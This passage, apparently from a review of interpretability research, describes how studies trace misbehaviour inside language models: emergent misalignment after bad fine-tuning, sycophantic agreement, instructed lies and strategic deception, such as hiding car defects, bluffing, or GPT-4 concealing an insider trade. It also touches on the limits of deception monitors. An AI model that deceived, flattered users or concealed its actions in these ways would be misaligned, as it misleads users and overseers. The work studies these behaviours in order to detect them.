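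A latent can score highly just because it helps the model write fluent advice, good or bad. To correct for this, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sample a good completion C′ from the same prompt and subtract its score. With made-up numbers:

| Latent | Score for the bad completion | Score for the good completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent advice | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hostile tone | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

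The fluency latent has the larger score for the bad completion, but the hostility latent does more to favor it over the good one. Both completions follow the same prompt, so aₜ is the same for both and only the gradients differ. The subtraction is therefore equivalent to tracing back from the output score log p(C) − log p(C′).

The average covers only the prompt, so the method misses latents that become active only while the model is writing its answer. The method also needs pairs from prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, which excludes prompts that it always answers badly.

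The formula also uses the component along the latent's direction instead of the latent's SAE activation. That component can be large even when the latent is inactive. In effect, the SAE supplies a list of directions to score, and latents with similar directions get similar scores.

### Two case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in score. Many of these latents point toward output tokens such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

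The second model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Here they used 148 pairs and again selected 100 latents.

They checked both lists by steering: they subtracted each latent in the misbehaving model to see if the behavior became rarer, and added it to a separate, well-behaved model to see if the behavior appeared. GPT-5 graded the answers. In both studies, many of the selected latents had effects outside the typical range for random latents.

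Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared these lists with the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the misbehaving and well-behaved models, the criterion Wang and colleagues had used for their shortlist. The lists chosen by attribution contained more latents that could steer the behavior in either direction, and the average effect of their latents was larger. They expect attribution's advantage to grow after broader training, which changes many activations unrelated to the misbehavior.

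This is good evidence that attribution makes a better shortlist. But attribution is meant to find the latents that caused an answer, and steering only tests whether a latent can cause one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not include a list chosen by gradient alone. Such a list should favor latents that steer well, but doing better in the steering test would not make it a better account of what caused the original answers.

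### One latent at the top of both lists

The same latent ranked first in both case studies. Steering with it also increased each behavior the most, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The text that activates it most is emotionally charged political argument, and the tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". Steering with it produces inflammatory answers, often with violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent and say that the overlap between the two case studies deserves further attention.

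The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since the chance of the same latent coming first in two unrelated rankings is about one in 2 million. But there are at least three other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that both models entered a similar internal state, in which provocative content is more acceptable, and that this state led one model to give malicious answers and the other to endorse beliefs it should have questioned.

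Another possibility is that the latent affects style in general. Bad completions in both studies may have been more heated than good ones. The latent would then make their wording more likely without causing their content. Steering strongly with the latent could also make a model say extreme things that a grader would count as misaligned in one study and as undesirable validation in the other.

The match could also be an artifact of the method. A direction could score highly in almost any comparison if activations vary widely along it and the loss is sensitive to it. An SAE may also merge several distinct causes into one latent. The steering results are some evidence against an artifact of the scoring formula, because they don't depend on that formula, but they do use the same direction.

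These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Experiment | Shared cause | Lever on style | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the latent at its average value in both models | Both behaviors become rarer | Answers become calmer but stay bad | Little change |
| Pair bad and good answers written in the same tone | The latent still ranks high | The latent falls in the ranking | The latent still ranks high |
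| Trace an unrelated behavior with calm wording | The latent ranks low | The latent ranks low | The latent ranks high |
| Repeat with another SAE and a path-averaged score | A similar direction ranks high | A similar direction ranks high | The top direction changes |

The first experiment would need a grader that judges what an answer recommends separately from how heated its tone is. The attribution score can't make this distinction, because it measures the probability of a particular text. Ablating the latent might make an angry piece of bad advice less likely but a polite version of the same advice more likely.

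Existing results don't show whether the provocative latent is a shared cause of the misbehavior or only affects the style of the answers. Wang and colleagues found that different latents produce different kinds of misbehavior. The toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm latent could cause factual errors. No single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior. So even if the provocative latent is a shared cause, it is probably only one of several.

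Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to separate persona from style in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read identical responses after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, so the difference in activations could not come from the wording of the response. Nadaf did this in four domains and extracted the directions they shared. About 82% of this persona subspace lay outside a subspace built in the same way from contrasts in style. This makes it less likely that style alone explains emergent misalignment, at least in this model. But the style subspace was built from differences such as formal and casual wording, so it might not capture a provocative tone.

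### Could cause and did cause

Steering often adds a much larger amount of a direction than the model would have without steering. So even if steering produces misaligned answers, the fine-tuned model may have produced its own bad answers through a different computation.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found several signs of this gap in four open-weight models. They selected about 30 latents per model whose activation had changed after fine-tuning and whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. About 20% of these caused coherent misalignment when added to a well-behaved model, while randomly chosen latents from the same pool almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one latent made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Adding the latent therefore exaggerated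 its role in the fine-tuned model, if it had one.

How much fine-tuning shifted a latent didn't predict how effective the latent was for steering. A latent's ability to cause misalignment also didn't predict its ability to remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the latent that had caused the most misalignment failed to realign the fine-tuned models across domains. Subtracting it should have helped if it had been the main cause.

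Vetter and colleagues also tried to raise each latent's activity by fine-tuning models on the web documents that most strongly activated it. The activity rose in 21 of 23 cases, but training on these human-written documents did not reliably cause coherent misalignment. This evidence is limited, because many of the outputs were incoherent or resembled web pages more than answers. Up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned after it was trained on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents.

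As with refusal, steering can work along many different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that many geometrically different vectors had equivalent effects on behavior. One therefore can't tell from behavior alone which of them, if any, the model uses.

A fairer test of what originally caused the misalignment would change the latent only by the amount that fine-tuning changed it. A researcher would restore the latent's original value in the misaligned model, then set the latent to its fine-tuned value in the original model. If the misalignment disappears in the first case and appears in the second, the latent's change is necessary and sufficient for the misalignment. If several latents contribute, the researcher would also have to change them in groups.

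Another approach is to block the latents during fine-tuning and see whether misalignment still develops. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) selected latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment. During fine-tuning, it added a penalty whenever one of these latents moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the trained task fell by only about 4%. The result suggests that fine-tuning relies on these latents when they are available, and it is stronger evidence for this than steering gives.

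When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the fine-tuning for longer, misalignment returned despite the penalty, apparently through other latents or layers, so the penalized latents may not be the only route. This resembles the backup heads in GPT-2, except that the alternative here comes from further training rather than from the existing network.

Nadaf obtained a more complete effect by removing the persona subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so it had no bad behavior to spread to other topics. The experiment therefore can't show that the subspace is specifically responsible for that spread.

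### How accurate the estimates are

Attribution scores can also misestimate what ablation would do, because the gradient may change along the way. Zhang and Wang show how to estimate and partly correct this error. For an output score M and a change Δa in an activation,

M(a + Δa) − M(a) ≈ g·Δa + ½ Δaᵀ H Δa

The first term is the ordinary attribution-patching estimate. In the second, H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The formula uses H only through the product HΔa, which takes one more backward pass to compute.

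Suppose the first term is 2 and the second is −0.6, so the corrected estimate is 1.4. The ratio of the two terms' sizes, 0.6/2 = 0.3, serves as a reliability score, and Zhang and Wang recommend checking components that score above about 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that inaccurate.

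The second derivatives have to cover the whole network after the component. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the component's own activation function, the correction made the estimates much worse, with errors above 750%. That curvature was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network after the component.

The full correction helps a lot in some cases and little in others. It can also overshoot if the change is large, so they developed a version that divides the change into several smaller steps. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

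| Model and task | Uncorrected | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 SAE latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 on the name task, and the uncorrected estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher. The estimates were probably this accurate because changing one latent moves the activation much less than replacing the output of a whole attention head. If they are similarly accurate in large chat models, errors in the gradient estimate are unlikely to explain why the provocative latent came first twice. However, the test used single-token answers in a small model, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing scored whole completions.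 Accurate estimates for separate latents can also miss effects that appear only when several change together.

### Learning the ranking

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) accounts for joint changes by learning the ranking. At every training step, the method chooses a random number k and gives each component the weight σ(s + c), where s is the component's adjustable score and c is a shared constant set so that the weights add up to k. A component with a weight of 0.9 keeps 90% of its normal activation and takes the other 10% from the contrasting run. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because k keeps changing, the same ranking has to work for both small and large circuits, with the larger circuits containing the smaller ones.

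The method leads the MIB benchmark with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, and a circuit that matches the full model has a faithfulness of 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits are good at producing the right answer but favor it much more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that favor the wrong answer.

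Arora and colleagues point out this weakness and add a measure that rewards small circuits for keeping the right answer, regardless of the margin. On that measure, their standard method did better than integrated gradients in some bases and slightly worse in others.

They also applied the method to emergent misalignment, ranking the changes that fine-tuning had made to a model's weights, which let them apply only the top-ranked changes to the original model. Besides bad medical and financial advice, they used harmless tasks with a similar pattern. In one, they trained a model on pirate-style questions and answers and checked whether it also talked like a pirate when answering questions in ordinary English.

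With 0.1% of the weight changes, the model recovered nearly all of the improvement on new examples of the trained task. The trained behavior needed less than 1% of the changes, and the side effects on other topics usually needed more. On some tasks, a very small set of changes preserved the trained behavior and almost eliminated the side effects, so the two don't always depend on the same weights.

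Bad medical advice in Qwen2.5-14B was an exception, appearing together with broad misalignment as Arora and colleagues applied more of the changes. Nadaf also failed to separate the trained behavior from its side effects in the same model, whereas Ustaomeroglu and Qu largely separated them in Llama-3.1-8B. The connection between bad advice and broad misalignment may therefore differ between models, although the three experiments also used different methods.

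Arora and colleagues trained the ranking of weight changes to reproduce the fine-tuning task, so it was not a trace of the misalignment itself. They could instead have trained it on a grader's score for misaligned answers, as they did for refusal. In that experiment, returning 1% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's weights to their values before instruction training removed most refusals with little loss of general ability.

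## Lies and strategic deception

A lie is harder to recognize from its wording than a refusal. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may have the fact wrong, or it may be following an instruction to lie, agreeing with a user who believes it, or giving a false answer to serve a goal. The output is the same in all four cases, but the computation behind it probably differs. A researcher who traces "Sydney" back through the network therefore can't tell from the output what kind of cause to look for, or whether two false answers belong in the same experiment.

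*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. The grading rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) doesn't count honest mistakes as deception, or false answers that the model openly labels as false. True statements can count if the model deliberately frames them to mislead.

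Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably responding only to the name. To tell a trained response from a strategy, a researcher has to change the situation, such as what the listener believes, and see whether the behavior changes too. Some cases remain unclear even after such tests. A model playing a deceptive character may only be continuing a story, and some prompts seem to change what the model treats as true, so that its false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues think the right label may be underdetermined for current models. If so, more than one description can fit the behavior that researchers want to explain, just as more than one explanation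 can.

A false answer may also come from chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user asks a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE". If the software always picks the most likely token up to this point, the model's internal state is the same in every run. When the user later asks for the number and the software samples the reply at random, different runs can give different numbers. The model can't have chosen those numbers earlier, because the runs were identical until then, so tracing a reply of "7" back to the first turn wouldn't find where it was chosen.

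Sampling can also produce a lie when the model gave the true answer a much higher probability. An output score for lying should therefore compare the log-probabilities of the true and false answers rather than record which one was sampled.

### Removing an instructed lie

Telling a model to lie makes it easier to distinguish lies from mistakes. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct factual questions with and without an instruction such as "Tell a lie". To find the attention heads involved, they used questions on which the probability of a wrong answer was below 0.1 without the instruction and above 0.9 with it. Ignorance can explain few of the false answers to these questions.

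The first method was the logit lens, which turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token predictions, as if that layer were the last. When the prompt asked for a lie about Australia's capital, the late layers predicted "Canberra" at the question mark. A few tokens later, at the markers that chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply, those layers predicted false candidates such as "Sydney".

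Ablation suggested that the markers matter for lying. Huan and colleagues set the MLP outputs at these positions to zero, five layers at a time. Doing this within roughly the first 15 layers made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The same ablation had little effect when the model was prompted to tell the truth. Blocking attention between particular positions suggested that information about the question's subject reaches the markers around layer 10, the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12, and the result reaches the last position around layer 13.

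Finally, they searched for the heads responsible for lying one at a time. They set the head whose removal reduced lying most to zero, then repeated the search with the chosen heads still at zero. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced the probability of a false answer to about the model's ordinary error rate.

This is good evidence that the 12 heads, at least as a group, are necessary for the instructed lie, but weaker evidence that they compute lies. A model that never received the instruction would also answer truthfully, so the heads may only carry the word "lie" from the prompt to the answer. The comparison with honest answers doesn't rule this out, because the honest prompts contain no instruction to avoid the obvious answer. A better control would be to ask for an Australian city other than the capital, so that the model has to avoid "Canberra" and write something like "Sydney"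 without lying. If removing the 12 heads brought back "Canberra" here too, they would serve a more general kind of instruction.

Huan and colleagues also steered layers 10 to 15 along a direction computed from honest and lying prompts. This raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% with the instruction to lie still in the prompt, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 61.3% to 59.7%. In a simulated sales conversation with no instruction to lie, steering gave better combinations of honesty and sales than changing the salesperson's prompt did. The direction therefore affects more than the response to the word "lie", but this doesn't show that the same is true of the 12 heads.

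### Heads shared with sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether a sycophantic model fails to detect the mistake or detects it and agrees regardless. For each attention head in twelve models, he measured how much the head's output differed between prompts where the user's belief was wrong and prompts where it was right. He did the same for a task he calls factual lying, then compared the top √N heads from each task, where N is the number of heads in the model. About one head should match by chance.

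Between 40% and 87% of the top heads matched, with a median of 67%. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of 15 matched. Across all heads, the two sets of scores had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Pandey also patched individual connections in two models. The effects of these patches on the two tasks correlated at 0.99 in Gemma 2 2B, and results were similar in Phi-4.

The name "factual lying" is misleading because the model isn't lying. The prompts ask whether a statement is true or false, and the measurement contrasts true statements with false ones. The overlap shows that many of the same heads respond to a false claim whether a user asserts it or a question presents it neutrally. When Pandey instructed seven models to lie, the overlap with sycophancy was lower, at 25% to 74%, and the correlations were 0.73 to 0.93.

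Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma 2 2B provides the most direct evidence that a model detects the mistake. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads had apparently been suppressing agreement. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

The results are less consistent in other models. The ranking used the size of the change in a head's output, which shows what the head responds to without showing what it causes. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching instead, the two tasks shared 10 and 11 of the top 15 heads in two small models. In Llama-3.1-8B they shared only 3, which is more than the 0.2 expected by chance but far fewer than the 21 of 32 that the first method found.

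The effect of removing the heads also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, setting the shared heads to zero lowered sycophancy by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the 57 shared heads with their averages had no more effect than replacing random heads. Patching them from runs in which the user was right shifted the answer, but recovered only about 13% of the difference between the runs. Pandey attributes the failed ablation to redundancy in large models, which is plausible given the backup heads in GPT-2. The claim in his title is therefore well supported in Gemma 2 2B and less so elsewhere.

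### A direction that reverses

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied how a model's representation of truth changes when the model lies. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The two resulting directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to diverge around layer 9, and were nearly opposite by the late layers.

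The team measured this rotation as the largest drop in cosine similarity between an early layer and a late one. This drop can range from 0 to 2, and it averaged 1.45 for lying. They then tested whether the heads that drive the lie also produce the rotation. They copied each head's average output from lying runs into honest runs, ranked the heads by how much this changed the answer, and patched up to 30 of the top heads together.

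A few heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, accounted for most of the effect on the answer. The rotation increased with this effect, while patching random heads barely changed the answer or the rotation. Yang and colleagues conclude that the lie and the rotation have a common cause, but they don't claim that the rotation causes the lie.

The rotation may be the false answer, measured before the model writes it, rather than a separate effect with the same cause. When a model lies, it swaps the answers "True" and "False" that it would give if honest. If the late layers mainly represent the word the model is about to write, the direction from false statements to true ones must reverse whenever the answers do. Any component that changes the answer would then also change the rotation.

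Other results fit this reading. The rotation was almost as large (1.40) when the model had to report whether an object was on someone else's left or right, which involves no lying. It was smaller (1.03) when the model failed to follow an instruction to lie, although that figure comes from only six prompts. For sycophancy, the rotation averaged 1.16 but was no larger than shuffling the true and false labels would produce (p = 0.63).

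In the experiment, when the model was instructed to lie but told the truth, its activations along the direction that distinguishes the two instructions still resembled those of successful lies. A monitor that reads this direction could therefore flag a truthful answer.

### A common source or a common final step

If the same attention heads matter for sycophancy and lying, they might detect that a claim is false, and each behavior might then use the result differently. In that case, the heads would be a promising place to monitor for dishonesty in general. But they might instead be a late step that turns a judgment into a word like "yes" or "no", and finding them would then explain little about why the model lied.

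Pandey's results suggest that the heads do not detect the user's errors themselves. In Gemma 2 2B, the top shared heads attended to much the same positions whether the user was right or wrong, but copied different information from them. Earlier components must therefore already have encoded the error, and the heads seem to pass that information on.

Some evidence supports the late step. In Gemma, the shared direction promotes words like "none" and "neither" at one end and "yup" and "agreed" at the other. Both of Pandey's main tasks require a negative word when the claim is false, so heads that prepare such words would rank highly in both. But removing these heads didn't damage the model's true-or-false answers, as it also should have if the model depended on them to write its verdict. Other heads may be able to write "True" and "False" without them.

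Many of the same heads also ranked near the top in five models when users asked for agreement with opinions that have no right answer, but the direction they wrote was almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. A head can carry different information for two behaviors, so finding the same heads in both doesn't establish that the behaviors share a computation.

The evidence best fits the view that these heads are part of a common route between the judgment and the answer. A researcher could test this by asking the model to reply "A" for a false claim in half of the prompts and "B" in the other half. Heads that pass on the judgment should still respond to false claims in the same way, while heads that only prepare a negative word should not. The test would also show how much of the rotation remains when lying no longer means writing the opposite word.

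### Five settings in which deception pays

An instructed lie starts with the instruction, so researchers know roughly where in the text to look for its origin. Strategic deception has no such starting point. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, searched for one in models that write out their reasoning before they act. They built five settings in which deceiving someone pays but the prompt never asks for it:

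| Setting | What the model gains | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Getting rid of its cards | Playing cards face down that don't match the rank it claims |
| Maze guide | Pay for every instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment advice | Commission | Recommending the product that pays the highest commission but is worst for the client |
| Used-car sale | Closing the sale | Concealing a known defect |
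| Job offer | Higher pay | Claiming a better offer that doesn't exist |

The software that runs each setting has access to the hidden cards, the full map and the list of defects, so it can label every action by rule. This avoids relying on people's unreliable judgments of whether a reply seems dishonest.

For each situation, Merrill and Srivastava sampled several reasoning traces and kept one that ended honestly and one that ended deceptively. They then cut each trace after a given sentence, had the model continue from that point 50 times, and counted the deceptive endings:

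deception rate after sentence k = deceptive continuations / 50

Suppose 10 of the 50 continuations after sentence 20 are deceptive, as are 35 of the 50 after sentence 21. The rate rises from 20% to 70%, so sentence 21 made deception much more likely, whatever it is about. Merrill and Srivastava call a rise of more than 30 points in one sentence a commitment juncture, or turning point. With 50 continuations after each sentence, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 10 points, so a rise that large is unlikely to be noise.

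Testing every sentence would have taken too much computation, so they first looked for the earliest point where the rate passed 50%, then repeatedly narrowed in on the largest rise. This took 14 or 15 cuts per trace, for 100,000 traces from four models.

### Most deceptive traces had no sharp turn

Only 16.0% to 58.2% of deceptive traces contained a turning point, depending on the model. The figures for honest traces count sharp falls in the deception rate:

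| Model | Deceptive traces with a sharp rise | Honest traces with a sharp fall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |

The share varied even more between settings, from 2.0% for Qwen-14B with the job offer to 81.8% for Qwen-7B in the maze. When a deceptive trace had a turning point, it came on average 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning.

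A trace may lack a turning point because the rate climbs from 10% to 90% in small steps, so no single sentence is responsible. The rate may also be high from the start because the prompt already makes deception likely. The first row of the table suggests that the second case is common in GPT-OSS-20B. Its honest traces usually had a sharp turn away from deception, while few of its deceptive traces had a sharp turn toward it. Qwen-7B shows the reverse pattern, which suggests that it usually started out closer to honesty.

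Keeping only situations that produced both outcomes also affects these figures. The method excludes any prompt that makes a model deceive every time, which may be the case a developer most wants to understand.

People could recognize many of the turning points. Merrill and Srivastava showed workers excerpts from traces that ended in deception and asked them to predict the outcome. When the excerpt stopped just before the turning-point sentence, the majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and found the rest unclear. When the excerpt included that sentence, the majority predicted deception in 78.7% of cases. In one card-game trace, the turning-point sentence begins "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is".

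### Patching heads at the turning point

The turning points are also partly predictable from the model's internal activity. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used attention patterns ranked a turning point above an ordinary sentence boundary 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that used the words of the reasoning did little better than guessing.

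To test whether particular attention heads matter, the researchers took the text up to a turning point and compared the deceptive next sentence from the trace with an honest one the model had also produced from that point. They ranked heads by attribution patching, then copied the top heads' outputs from the honest sentence into the deceptive one, token by token. The output score was the average probability per token of the deceptive sentence.

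They chose the heads using only the card game, taking the smallest set that at least halved this probability. The sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. Patching them cut the probability by 45.5% to 75.4% on new card-game examples. Patching the same heads in the other four settings cut it by 30.7% to 77.3%.

Patching random heads, including random heads from the same layers, usually reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by less than 15%, though the reduction was about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Patching the selected heads with averaged activations from unrelated deceptive sentences also reduced it less than patching from the honest sentence. As another control, the team added a direction pointing from honesty toward deception, which shouldn't make a deceptive sentence less likely. This had little effect in most models, but in GPT-OSS-20B it cut the probability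 by 50.6% in the other settings, compared with 77.3% for the honest patch. Much of the effect in that model may therefore come from disturbing sensitive heads.

Even in the other models, the score may partly measure wording. Halving the probability of each token makes a 14-token sentence about 16,000 times less likely, but the model could still express the same deceptive plan in other words. Since the honest sentence contains different words, copying its activations would push the model toward those words even if honesty played no role. The control with unrelated deceptive sentences doesn't fully address this, because the team averaged ten of them, which blurs information about specific words. A closer control would patch from a second deceptive sentence that the model produced from the same point. If that lowered the probability just as much, the heads would be carrying information about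 wording.

The steering experiment avoids this problem because it scores the model's final behavior. Merrill and Srivastava computed the average difference between honest and deceptive sentences at the selected heads in Qwen-7B. They gave the model the text before a turning point, added this difference while it wrote the next 50 tokens, then let it finish without steering. Deception fell in every setting, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. This is a modest effect in one model, measured from ten starting points per setting, but it shows that the heads can influence the decision as well as the phrasing. The team expects stronger or longer steering to have a larger effect.

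### What a moment in the text adds

Finding a turning point shows when in the text a model turns to deception, whereas patching tries to find where in the network the deception is computed. With fixed weights, the text so far determines every activation in the model. If 80% of the continuations from some point are honest, the network can't already contain a hidden decision at that point that guarantees deception. Finding a turning point can therefore rule out such a decision in the earlier text, which patching can't do.

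When the final answer depends on written reasoning, as the refusals of the distilled DeepSeek-R1 did, resampling also identifies which sentence to trace from. It provides a clean contrast because the honest and deceptive continuations share every activation up to that sentence, whereas prompts with and without an instruction to lie differ from the instruction onward.

But the two continuations in this contrast start from the same internal state, so the first difference between them is a randomly drawn token. The network only made that token likely enough to be drawn. Patching between the two sentences begins after the draw, so it can show how heads continue the chosen course but not what made a deceptive sentence likely. To study that, a researcher would have to patch the last position before the sentence with activations from a similar situation where the deception rate is much lower, then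 sample new endings. For the many traces without a turning point, the researcher would have to do this at several points or in the prompt itself.

### Acts and intentions

The labels in these experiments record what the model did but not why it did it. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that, in the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so a guide that makes a mistake gets the same label as one that misleads on purpose. A model that plays the wrong card by accident would also count as bluffing.

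Some of the behavior is also close to what the models were prompted to do. The maze guide's stated goal is to earn more by keeping the other player in the maze longer. The car seller must choose between two actions labeled as disclosing and concealing the issue, and a false claim in the card game is a legal move that the opponent expects. Shkolnikov argues that an objective does not become the model's own just because a prompt assigns it to a character. His example is an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader under pressure, traded on an inside tip and hid this from its manager. By this standard, the five settings show how models use deception to pursue a goal that someone else supplied. Such deception can still cause harm, and developers have reason to trace it, but it is weaker evidence about goals that a model might acquire in training. Planting a hidden goal through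 fine-tuning gives researchers a known objective, though Smith and colleagues expect it to be similarly difficult to determine what such a model believes and what motivates it.

Changing the incentives would help separate strategy from error and habit. This would be easy in Merrill and Srivastava's settings, where the maze guide could receive a flat fee, or the car buyer could already have an inspection report that lists the defect. If the model misleads people because of what they will then believe, it should deceive less often when misleading them earns nothing extra or no longer works. Shkolnikov reports that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer, in experiments on two families of open-weight models. Repeating the head patching on traces that pass this test, and comparing the results with those from traces that don't, would show whether the selected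 heads contribute to strategic deception or to false and unhelpful actions of any kind.

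## Attribution graphs in Claude: a harmful answer and a planted goal

The attention heads that Merrill and Srivastava patched can carry many kinds of information, so finding them doesn't show what they contribute to a deceptive sentence. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, trace answers through smaller units with recognizable themes. They draw the result as an attribution graph, a diagram of which units influenced which others in producing one output token. They introduced the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model already in public use.

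### Building the graph

To avoid tracing through individual neurons, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a substitute for the MLP blocks called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, resemble SAE latents, but an SAE rewrites the activation it reads, while a transcoder predicts what the MLP blocks will output. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the block in layer l is

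ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗ aₖ, summed over the layers k up to and including l

where aₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and Dₖₗ is a learned matrix that turns them into an output for layer l. Training penalizes both the error in ŷₗ and the activity of the features. The second penalty is a form of regularization. In the largest version for Haiku, it leaves about 235 of 30 million features active at each token.

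The substitute is far from perfect, with a normalized error in reproducing the MLP outputs of 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for an 18-layer research model. When the research model ran on its substitute, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

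To trace a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local version of the substitute that reproduces that answer exactly. Wherever the features miss part of an MLP block's output, an error node supplies the missing part. The researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, so each head reads from the same positions as in the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

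contribution of s to t = aₛ · wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of node s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to t. The arithmetic is exact, as in direct logit attribution, but it describes the substitute rather than Haiku. The error nodes guarantee that the substitute's answer matches Haiku's, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right.

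Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers next prune the graph backward from the output token. They rescale the connections into each node, ignoring their signs, so that they add up to 1. A node's influence is then the product of the connections along each path to the output, summed over all paths. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature A and 40% from feature B, while A gets half of its input from B and half from an error node. The influence of B is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The error node has an influence of 0.3, and the trace stops there because error nodes have no inputs. Removing the nodes with little influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behavior it explained. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand.

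### How much a graph explains

A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing features in that model. Across pairs of features, the influence of one on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. Predictions about effects one layer later were reasonably good, but the errors grew over further layers.

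The usual intervention fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. This forces the features before that layer to respond as the graph predicts, so checking those features can't show that the graph is wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and according to the paper, even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

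One common reason attribution graphs fail is that they treat attention patterns as fixed. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that a feature marking the text after "(B)" as correct promoted the answer, but not how the model matched that option to the question. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. In one disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

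The features are another choice of basis, and they can be too narrow for the question being asked. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher looking for the mechanism behind that word would have to decide which features to group together.

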